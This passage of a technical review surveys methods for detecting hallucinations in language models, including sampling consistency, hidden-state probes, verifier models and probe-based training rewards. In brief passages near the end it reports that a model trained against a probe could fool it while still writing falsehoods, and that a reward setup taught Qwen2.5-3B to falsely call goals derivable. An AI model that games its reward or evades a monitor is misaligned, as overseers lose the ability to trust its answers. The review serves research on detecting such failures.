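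The extra work gained little at the sentence level. On the GPT-3 biographies, FactSelfCheck's best AUC-PR was 92.5, against 93.6 for SelfCheckGPT, both using Llama-3.1-70B as the checker. The team also built a second test from 460 answers by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to varied questions, where 22% of the sentences contained an error. On that test, simple counting scored 48.5 and SelfCheckGPT scored 46.9.

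The gain is clearer for single facts. Sawczyn and colleagues had GPT-4o label 5,488 facts from the biographies by comparing them with Wikipedia. FactSelfCheck scored 93.4 on these and SelfCheckGPT scored 86.2, though SelfCheckGPT could only give each fact the score of the sentences it appeared in. FactSelfCheck still raised many false alarms, flagging 832 of the 1,783 correct facts (47%) at the threshold the team chose.

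Sawczyn and colleagues also tested whether the flags help a model correct errors. GPT-4o rewrote the biographies from memory, then judged the new sentences against Wikipedia. Without flags, 23% of the sentences were factual. This rose to 25% when GPT-4o was given a list of suspect sentences, and to 31% with a list of suspect facts. The team reports the larger gain as a 35.5% increase, which is relative to the starting point. The absolute gain was about 8 percentage points, and 64% of the sentences written with that list were still false. The team chose the thresholds for both lists on the same biographies, so the gain on new text could be smaller.

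Facts in this form work better for biographies than for mechanisms because they can leave out which part of a mechanism, or which moment, a sentence describes. For example, (potassium ions, flow into, nerve cell) is true of the sodium–potassium pump but false of the open channels. A sampled answer that correctly describes the pump could therefore count as support for the false claim that potassium flows in through the open channels.

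*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) presents ConFactCheck, which reduces the number of model calls by not resampling the passage. A tagging program picks out names, dates and numbers as key facts, and a small model writes a question for each one. The model that wrote the text, or a different one, then answers the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini checks whether the answers match the original facts. In the paper's example, a text lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2006. When asked for the years, the model answers 1978, 1986 and 2022, which makes the list suspect.

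A matching answer has to pass a second check. The method applies a statistical test to the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens behind the answer, to see whether they could be evenly spread. If they could, it treats the match as a lucky guess and flags the fact anyway. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, this check raised the AUC-PR from 0.66 to 0.73 with Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.79 to 0.80 with Qwen2.5-7B. These probabilities are not available for some commercial models, in which case an open model has to answer the questions.

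ConFactCheck is best seen as a method that needs less computation than SelfCheckGPT and has similar accuracy. On Natural Questions, it averaged 3.8 calls per answer, where SelfCheckGPT used 20 samples. With Llama, it took 9.5 seconds against 13.4, a proportionally smaller saving. Gupta and colleagues compared the two methods on four datasets with two models each. ConFactCheck had the higher AUC-PR in three of the eight comparisons, tied in one and had the lower in four, including both comparisons on the GPT-3 biographies (0.86 against 0.92, and 0.85 against 0.90).

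Names, dates and numbers are also the wrong places to look in many explanations. The nerve passage has none, and its error is in the word "into". This may be easy to fix, because Gupta and colleagues found that picking words at random worked almost as well as picking names (0.72 against 0.73 for Llama on Natural Questions). It seems possible to adapt the method to ask about directions, causes or the order of steps, but they did not test this.

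One of ConFactCheck's failure cases reflects a problem with the benchmark more than with the detector. A model correctly answered a question with the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, but wrongly added that it dates from 1952 (it was built between 1871 and 1888). ConFactCheck flagged the date, and the benchmark counted this as a false alarm because its label covered only the building's name. Datasets of short answers can therefore penalise a detector for finding real errors in the sentences around the answer.

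### Errors that the model repeats

All these methods assume that a model which doesn't know something will vary its answer. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a model repeats the same wrong answer instead. They recorded each model's most likely answer to questions from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and TriviaQA, a trivia set. For every wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They classed the error as self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the first answer, and as inconsistent otherwise.

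They then built two test sets for each model and dataset. One contained only repeated errors and the other only varying ones. Both had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers, so that a difference in scores would come from the kind of error. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ:

| Detector | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
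| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's own hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting varying errors and the worst at detecting repeated ones. Across the four models and two datasets, its AUROC on repeated errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Scores can fall below 0.5 because a repeated error has an entropy at or near zero, while some correct answers vary a little. For example, if 20% of the correct answers vary and no error does, an error never ranks above a correct answer and ties with it in 80% of pairs. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.40.

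This result is partly built into the test, because a method that looks for variation will fail on errors selected for having none. Its practical importance depends on how common such errors are. AUROC is an average over errors, so the AUROC for a mix of repeated and varying errors falls between the values for each kind. With the SciQ figures, semantic entropy would score about 0.78 if a quarter of the errors were repeated and about 0.67 if half were.

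Tan and colleagues counted the errors that vary between samples and the errors that repeat across them in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The varying errors became much rarer as the models grew. Repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors. If this trend holds for larger models, comparing samples will catch a shrinking fraction of their mistakes.

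Farquhar and colleagues, however, found that the AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for older models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled at a temperature of 1, which produces more variation than the 0.5 that Tan and colleagues used, so some of the errors that Tan and colleagues classed as repeated might have varied at the higher temperature. The classification also depends on the number of samples. An error that the model makes in 95% of samples has a 46% chance (0.95^15) of appearing in all 15.

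A larger experiment suggests that agreement is a weaker sign of correctness when a model nearly always agrees with itself. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. They had three GPT-4.1 models answer questions 50 times each, including four-option, graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. On the GPQA questions, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Its majority answers were wrong about 52% of the time overall, so high agreement barely lowered the risk of error. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, high-agreement answers to the same questions were wrong 36% of the time.

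Several features of this test limit how far its results apply to explanations. The participants wrote their own prompts, and those for the full GPT-4.1 did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. In a separate comparison with GPT-4.1 mini, asking for reasoning lowered the error rate of high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. Part of the agreement also came from a preference for options in certain positions, and free text has no such options. The models date from April 2025, but Ding's smaller check of three Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.7, pointed to the same overconfidence at the top of the range.

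### Reading the answer through a second model

If one model repeats an error, another may not. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. On the other 90%, Llama answered correctly, made a different mistake, or varied its answers. A detector can use any of these differences from Qwen.

The obvious way to do so is to have both models answer and compare, which takes 10 to 20 extra answers per question in the versions that Tan and colleagues cite. Their own method has the second model, which they call the verifier, only read. It processes the question and the first model's answer once, without writing anything. A probe, trained on labelled right and wrong answers, turns its hidden states into an error score s_V. Another probe does the same with the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, giving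 s_M. The final score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − λ) × s_M + λ × s_V

A validation set determines the weight λ, between 0 and 1. On Llama-3.1-8B's repeated errors in SciQ, adding Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. With probes trained on trivia and tested on the science questions, the AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.83. It rose for all four models on both datasets, though sometimes only slightly, as with Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ (from 0.83 to 0.84).

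Large verifiers helped mostly because they were better at judging the answers, and much less because they added a second opinion. For answers written by Qwen2.5-7B, the writer's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on repeated errors in SciQ. Adding a verifier with 3 billion parameters raised the combined score to between 0.836 and 0.845. Adding Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879, but Llama-3.1-70B alone reached 0.874. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best weight was λ = 1, which gives the writer's probe no weight.

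A probe on the verifier alone doesn't need the writer's hidden states, so it could check text from a commercial model. But training it requires answers labeled right or wrong, so it loses the main advantage of SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, which need no such labels. Tan and colleagues also used short answers in these experiments and did not test whether the method can find one false step in a paragraph.

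### Whether newer models share more errors

The 9.6% figure comes from two models released in 2024. A second model becomes less useful as different models' errors converge. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites earlier work, including a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, that found errors become more correlated as models become more capable.

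Their own study looks at pairs of models judging the same written claims. They used 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, and counted how often both models accepted a false claim. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation ρ, the rate of shared errors is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims will get past both, compared with 4% if the checkers were independent. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Halving each checker's error rate while ρ stays at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

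Gorbett and colleagues used two kinds of probe to read models' verdicts from their hidden states. With the first kind, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With the second kind, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A checker from another company is therefore a weak safeguard unless it is also more accurate. Tan and colleagues similarly found that a large verifier from the same family (0.869) did nearly as well as one from a different family (0.879).

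Other work from 2026 also finds that commercial models make overlapping errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found in studies of human forecasters. Forecasts exaggerate the problem, though, because a surprising event makes every well-informed forecaster wrong in the same direction, which does not happen with facts that are already known. Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong GPQA options more often than chance would predict, but only in the comparisons between the two smaller tiers of model.

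These figures are hard to compare with the 9.6% because two models that both misjudge a true-or-false claim necessarily make the same mistake, whereas two wrong answers to an open question can differ. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates how often two models are both wrong from how often they then give the same wrong answer. Among cases where at least one model is wrong, it multiplies the share in which both are wrong by the share of those in which they give the same wrong answer. If both are wrong in 40% of the cases and agree in half of these, the result is 20%. According to the paper's title, differences in how two models were produced, inferred from the models themselves, predict how often they fail together. None of these studies repeats the count by Tan and colleagues for the leading models of late 2026, so the current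 overlap in repeated errors is unknown.

Some shared errors can be found without labels. Gorbett and colleagues give each model a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models do so, they share an error. The same test would work for claims that potassium flows into the cell and out of it at a given moment. But the test misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those verdicts are as consistent as correct ones.

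To find errors of that kind, Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier on the hidden states of both models. Among claims that both models had accepted, it reached an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets, but the best methods they tried reached only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones. A classifier that used only one model's hidden states did just as well.

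## Detecting invented details from a model's hidden states

A probe needs no extra samples, because it reads hidden states that the model computes anyway. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tested this on 6,084 short statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. They made most of the false statements by taking a value from the wrong row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Their classifier, SAPLMA, is a small neural network that reads the hidden state at the end of a statement. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not rely on memorised facts about the test topic. With Llama 2 7B, it classified 83% of statements correctly on average, from 69% for chemical elements to 92% for cities. With the weaker OPT-6.7B, it reached 71%. On 245 sentences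 that OPT had generated, it reached no more than 64% unless they tuned the threshold on some of those sentences. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) re-tested the design on transformed versions of true and false statements and concluded that the signal relies on superficial resemblance.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the signal is strongest at the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Moving a linear probe from the last token of Mistral-7B's reply to those tokens raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia questions and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics. But a probe trained on one of ten datasets and tested on another rarely did better than the model's own token probabilities, except between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

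### Labelling names, dates and citations

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, by Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, applies probes to long answers, where true and false details often appear in the same sentence. The detector looks for false entities, meaning names, places, dates, quantities and references. An entity occupies particular tokens, so a probe can score it as soon as the model writes it. An atomic claim is harder to score this way because extracting it usually means rewording the sentence.

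To collect many invented details, Obeso and colleagues needed prompts that call for specifics. They took the 2,280 questions of LongFact, which Wei and colleagues had published with SAFE, and wrote about ten times as many new ones, which they call LongFact++. Most of the new questions concern 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA. Others ask for biographies, accounts of research with references throughout, or the facts behind landmark US court cases. After each question, they instructed the model to give as many names, numbers, dates and other details as possible.

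Claude 4 Sonnet then read each answer, picked out the entities and searched the web for each one. It labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The instructions required an entity to be correct in the context of its sentence, so a real name in the wrong place counted as an error. Claude sometimes listed entities that were not in the answer. In one illustration, it would flag the amount Accel Partners invested in Facebook, although the answer never mentioned Accel Partners. A simple program therefore discarded every entity that did not appear word for word in the answer. The main probes were trained on about 25,000 labelled answers from five open models.

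### A score for every token

The linear probe takes the hidden state hᵢ of token i from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. It multiplies each number in hᵢ by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. For Llama-3.3-70B, hᵢ has 8,192 numbers, so the probe has only 8,193 parameters. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

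Training has to deal with labels that cover more text than the error does. If Claude marks "born in 2002" as false, the mistake may lie entirely in the final token, "02", and there is no reason for "born" to look suspicious. The training loss therefore has two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) × Σ aᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω × Σ BCE(yₛ, highest pᵢ in s)

The first sum runs over tokens and the second over entities s. The label y is 1 for a false entity and 0 for a sound one, and tokens outside entities are also labeled 0. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −ln p when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when it is 0. Suppose the date in "born in 2002" is wrong and the phrase's four tokens score 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90. The first sum gives a loss of 3.00 + 3.00 + 2.30 + 0.11, or 8.41 before weighting, mostly from words that contain no error. The second sum uses only the highest score, 0.90, and gives 0.11. If the date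 were correct, that score would give a loss of 2.30, so the probe has to score every token of a sound entity low.

During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first gets feedback on every token and later learns to concentrate on the most informative one. The weight aᵢ is 10 inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. Without this weighting, ordinary words would dominate the first sum because they are much more numerous.

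A second version of the detector also trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), small matrices added to the model's existing weights in the layers before the probe. The adapters make false entities easier to separate, but they also change what the model writes. Without a safeguard, GPT-4.1 chose the altered Llama-3.1-8B over the original in only 36% of comparisons, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 71% to 63%. Obeso and colleagues recommend penalizing changes to the model's next-token probabilities. With a strong penalty, the altered model was chosen in 53% of comparisons, its MMLU accuracy returned to 71%, and the detector's AUROC was 0.890 instead of 0.894. Most of their other experiments, including those in the table below, used a lighter penalty that left Llama-3.1-8B's writing clearly worse. Running the adapters in a second copy of the model that only reads the text would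 avoid the problem but require extra computation.

### Results on long answers and other text

These are the AUROCs for answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024:

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact: long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench: medical questions | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA: short answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
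| MATH: mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On LongFact, at a 10% false positive rate, the probe with adapters detected 72% of the false entities, compared with 39% for semantic entropy.

The comparison on long text probably understates how well resampling can work. To score an entity by semantic entropy, Obeso and colleagues cut the answer off just before the entity, sampled ten continuations and grouped them by meaning. These continuations can differ simply because the model turns to another fact. Farquhar and colleagues have a version that avoids this problem by asking questions about each claim, but the comparison did not include it. The probes also had the advantage of training on thousands of labelled examples.

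The medical result is good evidence of transfer because the training data included no HealthBench answers. The trivia result in the table doesn't test transfer, since the main probes were also trained on trivia. In a separate experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of trivia-trained probes when tested on trivia. When tested on long answers, trivia-trained probes fell about 0.10 short of probes trained on long answers, even with more training data. Short answers are therefore a poor substitute for labelled explanations, although they are much cheaper to label.

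The probes' success on mathematics is more surprising, because they were trained to find false entities, and Orgad and colleagues had found little transfer between dissimilar tasks. But the test scores a whole solution by its most suspicious token and checks only whether the final answer is right, so it doesn't show that the probe found the faulty step. With Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe was no better than semantic entropy (0.845 against 0.852).

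Asking a model about its own text works much less well. Obeso and colleagues showed the two Llama models a sentence from an earlier answer and asked whether it contained a hallucination. The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on trivia, but between 0.58 and 0.68 on long answers. Training the models to answer this question helped only slightly. At least in these models, a simple probe recovered information from the hidden states that a direct question did not.

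Like the verifiers of Tan and colleagues, these probes can check text that another model wrote. Doing so usually lowered AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04 among the five models in the study, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes on larger models did better, and every probe did worse on text written by larger models. A small model may lack a fact that a larger model stated correctly. This pattern is a reason to be cautious about using an open model to check text from a much stronger commercial one.

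*External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) proposes that another model's hidden states may reveal false passages better than those of the model that wrote them. Two of the three models that wrote its test answers, TinyLlama and SmolLM2, have less than 2 billion parameters, so almost any larger model would contain more factual knowledge than they do. In TinyLlama's test answers, 59% of the tokens were in passages labelled as hallucinated.

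A useful detector also has to avoid flagging correct answers. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Obeso and colleagues stopped Llama-3.3-70B and had it decline to answer whenever the detector scored any token above 0.5. The share of questions it attempted fell from 76% to 19%, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 28% to 50%. Per 100 questions, wrong answers therefore fell from about 55 to about 10, but correct answers also fell, from about 21 to about 10. They conclude that the method is not yet reliable enough for deployment.

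### How far to trust the labels

The probe needs no documents when it runs, but training it required a web search for every entity. It can score a detail that no document mentions, though it has to generalise from details that a search could settle, or that the labeller treated as settled by one.

Obeso and colleagues checked Claude's labels in two main ways. First, a person searched for evidence on 50 randomly chosen entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could easily be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The second check used 100 Wikipedia passages that a model had reworded and then seeded with 904 known errors. Claude caught 729 of the errors (80.6%), but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities it picked out.

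These rates would produce many wrong flags in mostly accurate text. If 100 of 1,000 entities were false, the labeller would flag about 81 of them and 142 of the 900 correct ones, so only about 36% of its 223 flags would be right. If 500 were false, 403 of 482 flags would be right, or about 84%. The rates might differ for real answers, which the team suspects are harder to verify than Wikipedia passages. Some of the apparent false alarms may also be actual errors introduced during the rewording.

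Claude correctly labelled every planted error that it marked as an entity. It missed 175 others, none of which it had marked. In the training data, such errors are treated as ordinary words and labelled 0, which is one reason the loss gives words with that label little weight. The test also leaves them out, because it scores only the entities Claude marked. The AUROC of 0.90 therefore measures how well the probe sorts those entities, but not how many errors it would find elsewhere in the answer.

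Wrong flags also make the AUROC hard to interpret. A perfect detector would score every false entity 1 and every true one 0. If 10% of entities were false, only 36% of those Claude flagged would score 1, and the rest would tie with the unflagged ones. The detector's AUROC against Claude's labels would be 0.36 + 0.64 ÷ 2, or 0.68. A probe that reached 0.90 on such text would have to be predicting many of Claude's false alarms as well as real errors. If half the entities were false, the perfect detector would reach 0.92, and a probe's score of 0.90 could come mostly from detecting real errors. The prompts were meant to produce many errors, so the real data may be closer to the second case, but the result can't be carried over to more accurate text without better labels.

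A probe could learn to detect obscurity instead of falsehood. Obeso and colleagues instructed Claude to be sceptical of very specific or little-known claims and to choose "Insufficient Information" when it could not confirm them. They then counted these entities as hallucinated, along with those that Claude had found to be wrong. A correct measurement that appears only in one paywalled paper could therefore become a training example of an invented detail. FActScore has the same problem when it treats unsupported claims as false, but here the problem also affects what the probe learns.

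On 224 answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a probe's AUROC was 0.91 against Claude Sonnet 4's labels and 0.92 against those of the stronger Claude Opus 4, so changing the labeller made little difference. But both are Claude models and may share habits such as flagging obscure details. A larger sample checked by subject experts would be more informative than a second model from the same company. The more recent *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also takes its test labels from models, using high-capacity ones such as GPT-5.

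### Errors without an invented detail

The error in the nerve passage is the word "into", and the labelling instructions do not cover words like it. Training also discourages the probe from flagging such words, because every word outside a marked entity counts as correct. The mathematics results suggest that the probe detects something broader than false entities, so it might still respond to "into", but nobody has shown this for explanations.

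False causal links are a related difficulty because they may contain no false entity to mark. In the version of the passage that wrongly credits the sodium–potassium pump with bringing the voltage down, the pump is real and the numbers of ions are correct. The labeller sometimes marked longer stretches for errors in how real things relate, such as "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". Such stretches are a minority. Half of the marked entities in Llama-3.1-8B's answers are at most 5 tokens long, and 90% are at most 13. Dates, people and organisations are the most common types.

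An explanation can also apply a finding too widely. Suppose a trial tested a drug only in men over 60, and a model writes that the trial showed the drug works in adults. The drug and the trial are real, and "adults" correctly describes the participants, but the trial doesn't support the conclusion about other adults. A missing condition is even harder to detect. "Water boils at 100 °C" is true at sea level but false on a high mountain, and a token-level probe can't score words that were left out. Claude also labelled errors under instructions to ignore "small technicalities", and a missing condition in a scientific explanation can easily look like one.

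Some of the signal may also reflect the question more than the particular statement. On trivia, Orgad and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.76 from the last token of the question, before Mistral-7B had written anything, compared with 0.85 from the answer. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) built probes for this early stage. They sampled ten answers to each question and trained the probe to predict the share that were wrong. The probe also learns which tokens of the question to weight most.

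The experiments covered five models of about 9 billion parameters or fewer, on questions with short answers. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the best early probe's AUROC was 0.005 to 0.108 lower than that of the best method that reads the answer, depending on the model. On HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts, the gap was as large as 0.139. An early warning can help decide whether to search for evidence or pass the question to a stronger model, but it cannot pick out one wrong step in an explanation of a familiar mechanism, because it gives a single score to everything the model is about to write.

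### Using probes as training rewards

Besides flagging errors, a probe can supply the scores, or rewards, for reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Scoring factual claims with a search-equipped model is expensive, so in *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes on Google's Gemma-3-12B instead. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. They estimate that computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with about $344,000 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search.

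Their system starts with answers to LongFact++ questions. Gemini labelled these answers with the help of search. One probe finds where an entity begins and ends, and another estimates the chance that it is false. If that chance is high, a separate prompt has Gemma decide whether to keep, retract or correct the entity. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections. Gemma's reward is this score multiplied by ratings for how readable and relevant the reply is.

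Training a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable, because the model might learn to produce hidden states that the probe scores as accurate while still writing falsehoods. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the trained model's replies through a frozen copy of the original Gemma and computed the reward by applying the probe to that copy's hidden states. The trained model can then raise its score only by changing its words, although it could still learn wording that the probe misclassifies.

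The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but the trained model alone made only 10% fewer errors. Inserting its retractions and corrections into the answer as it wrote added 35 percentage points, because the model made fewer errors after seeing them. The repairs themselves added 13 points. The 58% also depends on generating 32 possible repairs for each suspect entity and using the probes to choose among them. Without any reinforcement learning, the original Gemma reduced hallucinations by roughly 31% with the same error-finding probes and inserted repairs.

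The trained model's answers averaged 63.4 checkable entities when no repairs were inserted, against 63.6 for the original, so the improvement did not come from including fewer of them. However, Gemini both labelled the training data and measured the final result, so a model that had learned to avoid Gemini's false alarms would also appear more accurate.

Prasad and colleagues then checked whether the probes still worked on the trained model's own hidden states. Without inserted repairs, 88% of the error-finding probes' flags were right, and the probes caught 61% of the hallucinations. With inserted repairs, the figures were 85% and 56%. Training was more likely to make the probes for retractions and corrections unreliable, because they had supplied the reward and the error-finding probes had not. But these probes chose about equally good repairs whether they read the hidden states of the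 trained model or the original model. This comparison covers one training run of 360 steps, and the team warns that further optimisation could change the result.

*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) uses a similar reward, based on internal signals, to train a system that does retrieve documents.

A probe can also keep working after training that teaches a model to give false answers. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B logic puzzles consisting of facts, rules and a goal, and asked whether the goal followed. They rewarded the model for answering "derivable" even without a valid proof, but rewarded "underivable" only if a program accepted the model's full list of everything that could be derived. Under some reward settings, the model learned to call most underivable goals derivable. On the simpler puzzles, a linear probe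 they had fitted before training could still read the correct answer from the model's hidden states. The reward did not depend on the probe, so the model had no incentive to hide the signal.

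## Head-to-head comparisons of detectors that use no search

Developers usually test a detector on their own choice of models, questions and labels, so an AUROC of 0.79 in one paper and 0.87 in another is little evidence of which detector is better. Three studies ran many detectors under the same conditions. One tested them on single claims, another on short answers, and the third on tasks from trivia to computer code.

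### Scoring a claim from its text alone

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested checkers that receive only one claim, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", without its source, the question it answered or the surrounding text. Methods such as SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy cannot be used in this setting because they send the original prompt again, and a sentence from a newspaper, for example, has no such prompt. A checker could still write new questions about the claim and compare the answers, much as Farquhar and colleagues did for paragraphs, but Vazhentsev and colleagues did not test this.

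The claims come from nine datasets. People wrote the claims in two of them. AVeriTeC has real-world claims in English, and X-Fact has short statements in 25 languages. Cities, Companies and CounterFact consist of simple statements such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland". GPT-3 wrote the statements in Common Claims, and the claims in UHead come from long answers by Mistral-7B about well-known subjects. Vazhentsev and colleagues built the last two sets from answers by Llama-3.1-8B. One uses PopQA, which has questions about entities whose popularity is known from their Wikipedia page views, and the other uses WildHallucinations, which has real user queries about subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

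A language model filtered five of the sets to remove claims that make no sense on their own, such as "He rose to international fame". This removed 55% of the UHead claims, which suggests that claims from long answers often depend on the sentences around them. The filter also required each claim to describe something unique to one named entity. "Potassium ions flow into the cell" would probably fail, because it doesn't say which cell or when. The remaining 52,668 claims are therefore much more about particular people, places and things than about mechanisms.

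The study compares 18 methods on three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Phi-4-mini). One of the simplest is sequence probability, which multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to the claim's tokens. A surprising word, such as the wrong country, lowers the result. Another method, which Vazhentsev and colleagues call a verbalised score, prompts the model with ten worked examples and instructions to explain its reasoning in one or two sentences and then write TRUE or FALSE. If the score is just the verdict, it has only two possible values, and the AUROC is the average of the share of false claims rejected and the share of true claims accepted. Having only two values would put the method at a disadvantage against those that can rank one suspicious claim above another.

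### How INTRA reads the hidden states

The team's own method, INTRA (Intrinsic Truthfulness Assessment), is a probe that combines many tokens and layers, whereas SAPLMA uses only one layer. INTRA processes the claim as if the model had written it in reply to the instruction "Generate true statement", and then works in four steps.

1. **Pool the tokens.** At each layer, INTRA takes a weighted average of the hidden states hᵢ of the claim's tokens. A learned list of numbers θ determines the weights:

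   αᵢ = exp(θ · hᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(θ · hₖ)

Suppose each word of "Potassium ions flow into the cell" is one token, and θ · h is 2 for "into" and 0 for the other five words. Then "into" gets a weight of 0.60 and each of the others gets 0.08.

2. **Classify each layer.** A linear classifier turns the pooled hidden state of layer l into a probability pₗ that the claim is true.

3. **Put the layers on one scale.** One layer's probabilities might all lie between 0.45 and 0.55, while another's range from 0.01 to 0.99. Quantile normalisation, written q, replaces each probability with a value that depends on its rank among that layer's probabilities, so a claim that ranks equally high in both layers gets the same value.

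4. **Combine the layers.** A regression gives each layer a weight βₗ and adds a constant b:

   INTRA = Σ βₗ q(pₗ) + b

The sum covers only the middle third of the model's layers (11 to 22 in Llama-3.1-8B). With these layers, the average AUROC for Llama was 0.777, compared with 0.744 for layer 16 alone and 0.653 for layers 0 to 8. The pooling and classifiers are fitted on one part of the training data and the regression weights on another, which keeps the regression from giving too much weight to layers that have overfitted their training examples.

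### Memory, search and a larger model

INTRA and nearly all the other trained methods learned only from PopQA claims. The PopQA test claims involve different entities and question templates but are the same kind of claim, so the other eight datasets better test how a method handles unfamiliar material. The table gives average AUROCs for the three small models, first over all nine datasets and then without PopQA. The second average is calculated from the published results for each dataset.

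| Method | All nine datasets | Without PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.688 | 0.683 |
| Asking the small model | 0.720 | 0.726 |
| INTRA | 0.733 | 0.717 |
| Asking the small model, with web search | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| Asking GPT-4.1, from memory | 0.840 | 0.839 |

INTRA has the highest average of the methods that use a small model and no search, but only because of its results on PopQA. On the other eight datasets, asking the model does slightly better overall. INTRA still leads with Llama (0.762 against 0.749) but falls behind with Ministral (0.711 against 0.730) and Phi (0.676 against 0.700). With Phi, two older kinds of probe also beat INTRA over all nine datasets, at 0.733 and 0.731 against 0.695. INTRA has a clearer advantage in speed, taking about 0.06 seconds per claim with Ministral, compared with 0.25 for asking the model and 0.95 for asking it with search.

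INTRA matches search only on Llama, where both average 0.777. It scores lower than search with Ministral (0.728 vs. 0.782) and Phi (0.695 vs. 0.765). The tie on Llama depends on PopQA, because search leads 0.783 to 0.762 on the other eight datasets.

The search method was also basic. It put the top five Google snippets into the prompt and had the small model decide. With Llama, this raised the AUROC only on the two sets of human-written claims, from 0.629 to 0.744 on AVeriTeC and from 0.519 to 0.733 on X-Fact. On the other seven sets it made no difference or lowered the AUROC slightly, possibly because fact-checkers had already investigated many of the human-written claims, so a search could return their verdicts. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that models can settle many claims from memory, but that their accuracy depends on how the prompt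 organises the additional information. A more careful pipeline might therefore have widened search's lead.

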